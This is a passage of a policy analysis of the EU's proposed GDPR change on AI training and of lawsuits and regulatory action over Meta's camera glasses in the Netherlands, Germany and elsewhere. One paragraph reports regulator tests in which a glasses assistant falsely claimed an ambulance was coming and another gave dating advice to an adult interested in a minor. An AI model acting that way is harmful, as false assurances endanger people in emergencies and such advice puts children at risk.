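Supporters also want one rule for the whole EU. The GDPR already applies in every member state, but national authorities and courts sometimes interpret it differently. The EDPB can issue an opinion to coordinate them. An article in the GDPR would bind companies and national authorities, whereas an EDPB opinion, according to the Cypriot note, does not directly bind either.

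This is a good argument for settling the principle in legislation, but the article can't make regulators' decisions as uniform as the argument implies. Authorities in Dublin and Hamburg could both accept that training an assistant is a legitimate interest, then weigh it differently against the interests of a woman at a tram stop. Some advocates of reform see the same limit. Truth on the Market, a blog on law and economics, argued in March that changing the GDPR's text would achieve too little without changes to its enforcement. In June it criticised the Council for dropping the AI provision while giving the EDPB a larger role.

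The broadest argument for the change is competitiveness. Aura Salla, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, likewise complained in a statement, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, that the reform had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction when the Council backed away from simplifying the GDPR.

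Requiring every developer to get consent can favour large platforms, because the companies with the most users can get it most easily. Meta can use a pop-up to ask hundreds of millions of users to agree. A European start-up that collects public web pages has no user accounts and often no way to reach the people mentioned on those pages. Legitimate interest gives the start-up a possible alternative to consent.

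Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the Council's position as a compromise between these goals and privacy. She said in a statement quoted by The Brussels Times that it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

### Would large American companies gain most?

noyb's main economic objection is that the reform would help the wrong companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta have collected personal data for decades, it argues, while most European companies have neither comparable data nor the money to compete. European companies also store much of their own data on foreign platforms, and noyb expects some of it to flow to AI providers in the United States or China.

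Supporters can reply that the article would apply equally to everyone. A European hospital group or carmaker may hold valuable data that no American company has, and a clearer legal basis might encourage it to develop its own models. Start-ups that use public data would benefit too.

But even if the same rules apply to everyone, a company with far more data would benefit more. Article 88bis would not give a European start-up access to anything Meta has collected. Meta's advantage is especially clear with smart glasses, because it sells the devices, runs the assistant and receives the pictures, while a European robotics company would have to recruit people to record similar footage or buy it from somebody else. For this kind of data, noyb is probably right that companies such as Meta would gain the most.

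Salla seems to recognise part of the problem. She would prefer European companies to use European data in Europe, but she has suggested including it in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Neither version of the AI article contains such a condition.

Germany's proposal to exempt low-risk data processing from much of the GDPR was aimed more directly at smaller organisations, but it would also have reduced protection for the people whose data they hold. The Council chose a more modest measure, which would have the Commission report on whether the GDPR's requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

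### Objections about privacy

noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation", a phrase it had already used for the leaked Irish draft in noyb's *KI* (2026). It argues that people entered their data into chats and social networks years ago without expecting a company to train AI on it. Supporters can answer that the balancing test still takes people's expectations into account, and that the rule on purpose limitation stays in force. This reply is convincing only if authorities and courts apply both rules as strictly as they do now.

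In March, EDRi wrote that policymakers negotiating the package were listening to critics, although it still saw dangerous risks in it. EDRi has since come out against the general permission for AI training. Assurances that the old safeguards remain are unlikely to satisfy it, because the Council removed additional safeguards that even the Commission had proposed.

The European education unions object especially to how the change could affect children, although the existing balancing test already protects them. The Council would have given up little by keeping the Commission's explicit reference to children, and doing so could have eased the unions' fear of a presumption in favour of AI.

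The data protection authorities' objection is awkward for supporters, because an article that gives companies much more certainty must also make some training easier to defend. Supporters can reasonably answer that the article would only remove unfounded doubts about the legal basis. But Germany insists on an article as well as the recital, which suggests that at least one government expects the article to have a practical effect.

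The GDPR already has special rules for particular activities, including direct marketing and fully automated decisions, which weakens Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia's objection about technological neutrality. Legislators could reasonably decide that AI training also needs its own rule.

The GDPR's existing rules say that direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, but they also give people an unconditional right to object to it. The Commission's proposed article did the same for AI. The Council kept the statement about legitimate interest but dropped the unconditional right, so its version is harder to defend as a normal addition to the GDPR.

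### Objections to the sensitive-data exception

The Netherlands criticized the proposed exception for sensitive data more sharply than the recital on legitimate interest. In its June comments, it said it had repeatedly asked the Council to delete the exception because it would reduce the incentive to choose privacy-friendly sources in the first place.

The Dutch government was particularly worried about the rule that lets a developer keep sensitive data in a model if removing it would take disproportionate effort. It argued that the more data a company uses, the easier it becomes to show that removing some of it is too much work, which could give carelessly built systems an advantage over carefully built ones. If the exception had to stay, the Netherlands wanted it to apply only where removal was technically impossible.

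Czechia, by contrast, objected to the stricter phrase "manifestly disproportionate effort" because the GDPR does not use it, and considered proposing to delete "manifestly". Poland took a middle position: it saw a need for legal clarity but suggested limiting the exception to processing that is "strictly unintended and unavoidable" despite proper safeguards.

In reply to the Dutch criticism, the Council can point out that a developer would have to take effective measures to avoid sensitive data before it could use the exception. That would disqualify a company that made no effort. But it would not entirely remove the incentive, because authorities would have to judge what counts as a serious effort in a collection of millions of clips. For example, Meta could always have filtered out more scenes outside clinics, but proving that it should have would be expensive for an authority.

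### Objections to the procedure

noyb complains that the Commission neither assessed the effects on fundamental rights nor directly involved its expert group on data protection. The Commission's justification was that the package simplifies existing law and changes little of substance.

This justification is weak for provisions that governments have argued about for a year. The Cypriot note acknowledged that a significant number of governments had raised the lack of an impact assessment, which had made the proposal harder to examine. An assessment could have estimated how many European companies avoid AI training because of the GDPR. Without one, neither supporters nor opponents can show how much the article would help or how many more people's data companies would use.

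People who disagree on the substance also share the concern about procedure. Germany wanted an impact assessment because it feared new cookie rules would harm companies, while noyb wants one because it fears the AI article will harm people's rights.

### What Parliament has to decide

Two members lead Parliament's work on the reform. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, represents the civil liberties committee, and Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represents the industry committee. Salla ran Meta's EU affairs office in Brussels until 2023.

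Kaljurand and Salla disagree about the purpose of the reform. Kaljurand says she will not compromise on data protection and does not believe that Europe can become more competitive by weakening fundamental rights. Salla wants a genuine programme of deregulation and accuses the Social Democrats, among others, of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. Each needs a majority, so their public statements may partly be opening positions for negotiation.

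The two have presented a first draft of Parliament's position, and other members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments to it. In early October, Kaljurand said they were working through the amendments. Many will concern cookies or other parts of the package, but the AI article is one of the most contested provisions.

The EPP is the largest group in Parliament but has no majority. It can compromise with the Social Democrats and liberals, or seek votes from the groups to its right, as it did on sustainability rules for companies in November 2025. A compromise in the centre would make Parliament more likely to ask for stronger safeguards, such as the unconditional right to object. Votes from the right would make it easier for Salla to defend a broad permission for AI training.

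Lithuania takes over the Council presidency in January, so it will negotiate for the Council in the trilogue if Parliament adopts its position in February as planned. Greece takes over the presidency in July.

The AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus took a little over three months from Parliament's position to final approval. At the same speed, the data part would be ready in early summer 2027. But legislators had to finish the AI Act part before an August deadline, and they face no similar deadline for the GDPR changes. Because the two lead negotiators also disagree so much, the second half of 2027 or later seems more realistic.

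## What are regulators and courts doing about the glasses now?

A court in Amsterdam is due to decide by 24 December 2026 whether Meta may keep selling its glasses in the Netherlands and whether it may train AI on recordings of people there. Most of the other European cases concern secret filming or misleading advertising, and the GDPR reform would barely affect them. The reform is more likely to weaken the Dutch demand to stop the training, because that demand depends mainly on the GDPR.

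### The case in Amsterdam

Three Dutch organisations are suing Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica: Offlimits, which fights online abuse and runs a helpline for victims; The Firewall, a foundation that campaigns against large technology companies; and the Consumentenbond, a consumer association. On 29 September, The Firewall announced that it and Offlimits were giving Meta two weeks to take the glasses off the Dutch market. Meta did not respond, according to *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026). The Consumentenbond (2026) brought its own suit because Meta refused to change the glasses. The court heard both cases together on 26 November.

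Both are *kort geding* cases, a Dutch procedure for urgent matters. Within weeks, the judge can order a company to stop doing something, but the order is provisional and does not bind a court that later hears the full case. The judge can also refuse to issue an order because the dispute is too complicated to settle so quickly. *Stop de Meta AI bril*, The Firewall's campaign page for the case, listed 10 December as the expected ruling date, while Soares gives 24 December as the latest date.

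The organisations mainly accuse Meta of breaking privacy rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril 'normaliseert massasurveillance', vinden tegenstanders* (2026). Otto Volgenant, the lawyer for Offlimits, argues that secretly filming people violates their fundamental right to privacy and the GDPR, and is often a crime. He adds that Meta itself breaks the GDPR and commits an offence when it processes the recordings. Darroch reports that the lawyers' letter to Meta made the same argument about AI training.

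The Dutch Criminal Code punishes secretly filming someone in a home or another place closed to the public. A separate offence for public places covers cameras set up for the purpose, so Meta could dispute whether it covers a camera that someone wears. The code also covers people who hold a secretly made picture if they know, or should suspect, how it was made. The claimants could use that rule against Meta for footage from a bedroom or changing room, but it is much less likely to help the woman at the tram stop.

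The claimants go further than the evidence on one point. Volgenant says that all recordings end up in Meta's systems, and the Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, said much the same in Dagblad010's *Consumentenbond wil verbod op camerabril Meta om privacyzorgen* (2026). Meta says that gallery videos stay on the wearer's devices unless the wearer shares them or uses certain cloud features, and the Hamburg study could neither confirm nor refute this. If the judge believes Meta, the dispute about training will cover only pictures for the assistant and material that wearers share.

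Meta's lawyers told the court that the company had not designed the glasses for secret filming and was not responsible for misuse (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). They added that people can misuse any product, that many other companies sell similar glasses, and that a ban would harm the great majority of customers, who bought theirs for legitimate reasons (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Meta*).

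In The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, its chair, Eric Smit, points out that people could easily see the camera on Google Glass, an earlier pair of smart glasses, and disliked those who wore it. He believes Meta hid its camera in a popular frame to avoid the same reaction. Meta could reply that people prefer attractive glasses. The judge may not have to decide what Meta's motive was, because Dutch law can also hold a company liable for creating a danger without taking reasonable precautions. How well the recording light works would then matter a great deal. The Consumentenbond said in September that it could still film with a sticker over the light, although Meta had tightened its check for a covered light in late August. The Consumentenbond may have tested the glasses before that update, or the sticker may have let through enough daylight to fool the sensor.

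The argument about misuse is not relevant to the demand to stop training. A wearer who asks the assistant about an old post office is using the glasses as Meta intended, and Meta then decides what to do with the picture.

Meta also argued that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator. This argument is fairly strong against a sales ban, since the GDPR regulates what companies do with data rather than which products they may sell. It is weaker against the demand about training, because the GDPR lets people go to court without waiting for a regulator. In 2022, in another case against Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that national law may also allow consumer associations to sue over GDPR breaches without a mandate from individual victims.

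### Does Meta hide faces before it receives a picture?

According to The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*, Meta's lawyers also said at the hearing that the device hides faces before it sends a picture to Meta's servers in Europe. This claim bears directly on training. When the judge asked how the device does this, they said that a grey oval covers the face. They also said that the assistant does not describe people's facial features or answer requests to identify them.

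If this were true of every picture, the one Meta receives of the woman at the tram stop would not show her face, and Meta would have a much better case in the balancing test, now and after the reform.

The Firewall's Kas Jansma and Richard Jong tested the claim by looking through the glasses at photos of famous people and asking Meta AI who they were. It named Donald Trump, Tim Cook, Mark Rutte and Mark Zuckerberg, among others. It also described one man's moustache and said that another person looked happy because the corners of the mouth turned up. Jansma and Jong then covered the faces with grey ovals and shared the edited photos with Meta AI, which could no longer name anyone.

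The test is good evidence that Meta's system does not always hide faces, since the assistant could hardly have described a moustache if a grey oval had covered it. But The Firewall is a party to the case, and it used photos of celebrities rather than live strangers. The face-detection software may treat a picture on a screen differently from a person across the street. The Hamburg investigators saw the app mask faces in images on the phone, but they could not see what the app sent to Meta.

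The Firewall says that Meta gave the court no evidence of how the masking works. A judge in urgent proceedings has little time to find out, but a regulator could test the glasses on volunteers and compare the pictures the glasses took with those that reached Meta's servers.

### What the reform could change for the Dutch claims

The judge has to apply the GDPR as it stands, so the Council's Article 88bis cannot directly help Meta in December. Meta could still argue that the article shows that the EU's governments consider legitimate interest suitable for AI training, and the claimants could answer that nobody would need a new article if the law already allowed this. Neither argument should carry much weight while the text is still under negotiation.

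The GDPR reform could matter more if the court grants an order that is still in force when the reform takes effect. The Firewall's campaign page lists five demands.

| What Offlimits and The Firewall want | Would the proposed AI article weaken the demand? |
|---|---|
| No more Dutch sales of glasses that can record people unnoticed without their explicit prior consent | Hardly, because the demand concerns recording |
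| Changes to glasses already in use, so that they record only with explicit consent, or parents' consent for children | Hardly, for the same reason |
| No processing of recordings of people living in the Netherlands without a valid legal basis under the GDPR | Somewhat, because Meta could cite the article for both answering wearers and training |
| No transfer of data about people in the Netherlands to countries outside Europe that protect privacy poorly | No, because the article does not deal with transfers |
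| No AI training on images or sound of people in the Netherlands that the glasses recorded | Yes, more than any other demand |

The claimants would accept an exception to the sales ban for visually impaired people who use camera glasses on medical advice, as long as the glasses only describe the surroundings and cannot record.

On training, the claimants ask for more than the GDPR clearly gives them. They want a complete ban, and their formal demand insisted on the explicit consent of everyone in the picture. The Dutch government reads the law differently. In written answers from 2025, published by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of the Dutch parliament), it said the GDPR can allow a company to process personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interest, if the company meets the other conditions. Another set of answers in the Tweede Kamer's records mentions the rights of access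 and objection as ways to limit the effect on people. Bystanders can rarely use either right, which gives the claimants a better argument than the lack of consent.

The court's reasons would therefore matter as much as its order. If it stopped the training because legitimate interest can never cover AI, Meta could ask it to lift the order as soon as the reform took effect. If the reason was instead that bystanders don't expect the training and can't object to it, the new article would help Meta much less, and Meta would also have to change the glasses or the training, for example by reliably masking faces.

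Meta could also win in court without any reform. Two organisations tried in German courts in 2025 to stop it from training AI on users' posts, and both failed, as Pesch recounts in *AI hot mess*. But training on posts that users chose to publish is easier for Meta to defend than training on pictures of strangers.

### What the Dutch regulator has done

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, supervises both privacy and AI. It examined six models of AI camera glasses sold in the Netherlands, and on 19 November it advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026). The AP did not name the models because it had tested only a sample, so the results cannot be treated as findings about Meta's glasses.

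The tests that attracted attention concerned user safety. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) describes a staged emergency in which someone asked the glasses for resuscitation advice. The assistant repeatedly said that an ambulance was on its way, although none was. Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who expressed interest in a minor.

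In September, the AP warned wearers that they may not share recognisable pictures of other people, publish them or use them for other purposes without permission from everyone in the picture (Quell, 2026, *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed*). This sounds stricter than the EDPB's view three weeks later, which leaves room for private sharing under the household exemption.

The AP also wants cafés and festivals to ban the glasses in their house rules, as several music venues already do. Where staff enforce such a ban, it protects people from both secret filming and AI training, because there is no footage to train on. But house rules don't apply on public streets, so they don't protect the woman at the tram stop.

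Like the Dutch cabinet, the AP opposes a general ban. In *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticises the regulator for leaving the glasses on the market despite the safety risks. The Firewall says it had to sue because regulators do not enforce existing laws.

That criticism is partly fair. The AP's advice asks buyers, wearers and venue owners to change their behaviour, but does not require Meta to do anything about training. Ireland's DPC normally leads on Meta, but the GDPR also lets another authority act alone for up to three months if people's rights urgently need protection. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used this power in 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising temporarily, and the EDPB then extended the ban to the European Economic Area. The AP could try something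 similar for footage of bystanders, although it would have to explain why the matter is urgent more than a year after the glasses went on sale in the Netherlands.

### German cases against the sellers

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November. Soares reports that the federation accuses the company of failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. It has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising.

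Under EU consumer law, a seller can mislead customers by leaving out information they need to decide whether to buy. The federation will therefore have to show that ordinary buyers run a real legal risk. It could cite the Hamburg authority's strict view of filming in public, and Ray-Ban could cite the EDPB's more lenient one. National laws on secret recording would support a warning even for wearers whom the GDPR exempts.

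As Soares describes them, neither German action seeks a court order to stop AI training, so the reform would have little effect on either. A victory could lead to a warning on the box or in the advertising. That might discourage some people from buying the glasses, but it would not determine what Meta may do with the pictures it has obtained.

HateAid filed a criminal complaint on 12 August, according to MLex's *Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses target of criminal complaint in Germany* (2026). The complaint, which is with the Frankfurt prosecutors' cybercrime unit, names managers at Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley as well as four retailers. Section 8 of Germany's data protection act for telecommunications and digital services bans the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for filming or listening to people unnoticed. Notebookcheck explains that offenders face a fine or up to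 two years in prison, and that the state can confiscate their profits.

HateAid singles out the second-generation Wayfarer because it is almost impossible to tell from the ordinary sunglasses, which supports the first half of the definition. The second half is harder to prove because a prosecutor has to show that the device is intended for secret filming, and Meta can point to the light, the other functions and its terms of use. The Federal Network Agency has sided with Meta on the light.

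The agency has interpreted the rule broadly before. In 2017 it banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll sold as a toy, because strangers could use its wireless connection to listen to children unnoticed. A prosecutor could cite the ban to argue that a product's official purpose is not decisive. Meta would answer that the doll had no recording light.

HateAid's criminal complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and they may decide not to charge anyone. The complaint concerns the sale of a disguised camera, so the reform would not weaken it, and a conviction would not by itself make AI training on existing footage unlawful.

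### Steps in other countries

The news site Eunews reports that England and Wales banned Meta's glasses from their courts in August to protect witnesses. On 2 September, Hamburg's state parliament called for the glasses to be banned on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools, but the motion is not binding unless it becomes a rule. Such bans reduce the amount of footage and do not depend on the GDPR's rules on AI.

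Regulators may receive few complaints from people filmed by the glasses. The Brussels Times' *Women in Brussels 'filmed without their knowledge'* describes an investigation by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF into men who secretly filmed women. At that point, nobody had filed a formal complaint about the glasses with Belgium's data protection authority. Many people would not have known they had been recorded, so the lack of complaints doesn't mean they had nothing to complain about.

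The dispute over training is also before an American court. Hong (2026) reported in September on a lawsuit accusing Meta of using glasses footage as AI training data without properly disclosing how it handled the recordings. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes a suit by dozens of consumers that now includes claims for bystanders who never agreed to be recorded or to have the footage used for training.

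A change to the GDPR would not affect these American claims. The suits could still help Europeans, because American courts can require companies to hand over internal documents before a trial. If those documents showed how Meta selects footage and masks faces, European regulators would have better evidence than Meta's help pages and annotators' memories. Meta may settle before handing them over, or persuade the court to keep them secret.

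### Five governments ask for a common position

The governments of Germany, France, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands want the EU to agree on a common approach to smart glasses. Soares reports that they are worried about face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. A common approach could help because people can wear the same glasses in Amsterdam and Brussels, and Meta can train one model on footage from both cities.

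Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied at a meeting of EU ministers around the beginning of December. She acknowledged that the glasses need safeguards and said that their benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law, but she expressed confidence in the existing rules. Commission spokesperson Markus Lammert had answered similarly in September, calling the EU's legal framework robust and saying that data protection authorities were responsible for enforcing it.

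Brandstätter and Howse (2026) reported in *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* that the authorities were already working on a joint response by then. The result was the EDPB's non-binding statement of October, which did not satisfy consumer groups. Nine days later their European federation, BEUC, wrote to Virkkunen, her fellow commissioner Michael McGrath and the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus. In *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, BEUC asks the EU to assess the risks and strengthen the safeguards.

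Virkkunen has a point about secret filming, since several existing laws already restrict it. Her confidence is harder to justify when it comes to AI training. The Commission has proposed changing the GDPR, one of the rules she relies on, in a way that would make training easier to defend, even if the balancing test remains.

Germany pressed hardest for an article on AI training, but it reportedly voted against the whole package in October because of the cookie rules. Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Spain were not reported to have voted against it, though some or all of them may have abstained. Spain and the Netherlands had both asked for stricter conditions on AI training during the negotiations.

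A government can support AI training in general and still want limits on cameras in glasses. But the Council's article contains no exception for footage of bystanders. If the five governments want one, next year's negotiations with Parliament would be an obvious time to seek it. The exception could, for example, cover recordings of people who had no practical way of knowing about the camera.

### Which laws would stay the same?

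The Digital Omnibus would not replace national criminal law, image rights or consumer law, and its data provisions would not change the AI Act's limits on face recognition. These laws mostly govern how someone makes, sells or publishes a recording, so they protect people from AI training only in some situations.

| Law | What it mainly restricts | Could it stop AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| National criminal law | Secret recording, especially in private places | Sometimes, if it also bans keeping or using the recording |
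| Image rights | Publishing or distributing someone's picture | Rarely, because a company can train on a picture without publishing it |
| Consumer law | Misleading or unfair treatment of buyers | Not directly, but it may force a seller to disclose the training |
| AI Act | Particular uses of AI, including some face recognition | Rarely, because it has no general ban on training with pictures of people |

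German criminal law punishes anyone who records another person's private conversation without authority, and anyone who uses such a recording or passes it on. If a live AI session captured two people talking quietly in a café, they could argue that training on the audio was an unlawful use. The woman on her phone at the tram stop would have a weaker case, because a court might not consider a conversation private if everyone nearby could hear it.

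The reform might still affect such cases indirectly. German and Dutch law punish these acts only if the person had no right to do them. Meta could argue that meeting the conditions of the new GDPR article gives it that right. The argument would not help the wearer who made the secret recording, and it would work for Meta only if the training passed the balancing test.

Image rights are more useful once someone posts the footage. In Germany, a person generally needs consent to distribute or publicly display a recognisable picture of someone else, with exceptions for demonstrations and for people who appear in the background of a scene. The background exception might cover the woman at the tram stop even if the wearer posted the video on a public account. If only Meta's assistant receives her picture, nobody has displayed it publicly.

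The AI Act's bans on face recognition may not cover private use of smart glasses. The Act bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV, but pictures from glasses don't clearly count as either. Its ban on identifying people in public in real time applies to law enforcement, not to private wearers. Other systems that identify people at a distance count as high-risk, but this year's amendment to the Act postponed the obligations for them.

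The Firewall says that the Act expressly forbids emotion recognition systems, and that the assistant broke this rule when it described a happy face. But the provision it quotes covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An employer could not use the glasses to monitor whether staff look cheerful, but the ban would not apply to a wearer who asked whether a stranger in a café looked cheerful.

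People who want to stay anonymous in the street therefore depend more on Article 9 of the GDPR. The Council's exception for biometric verification would not let Meta identify strangers.
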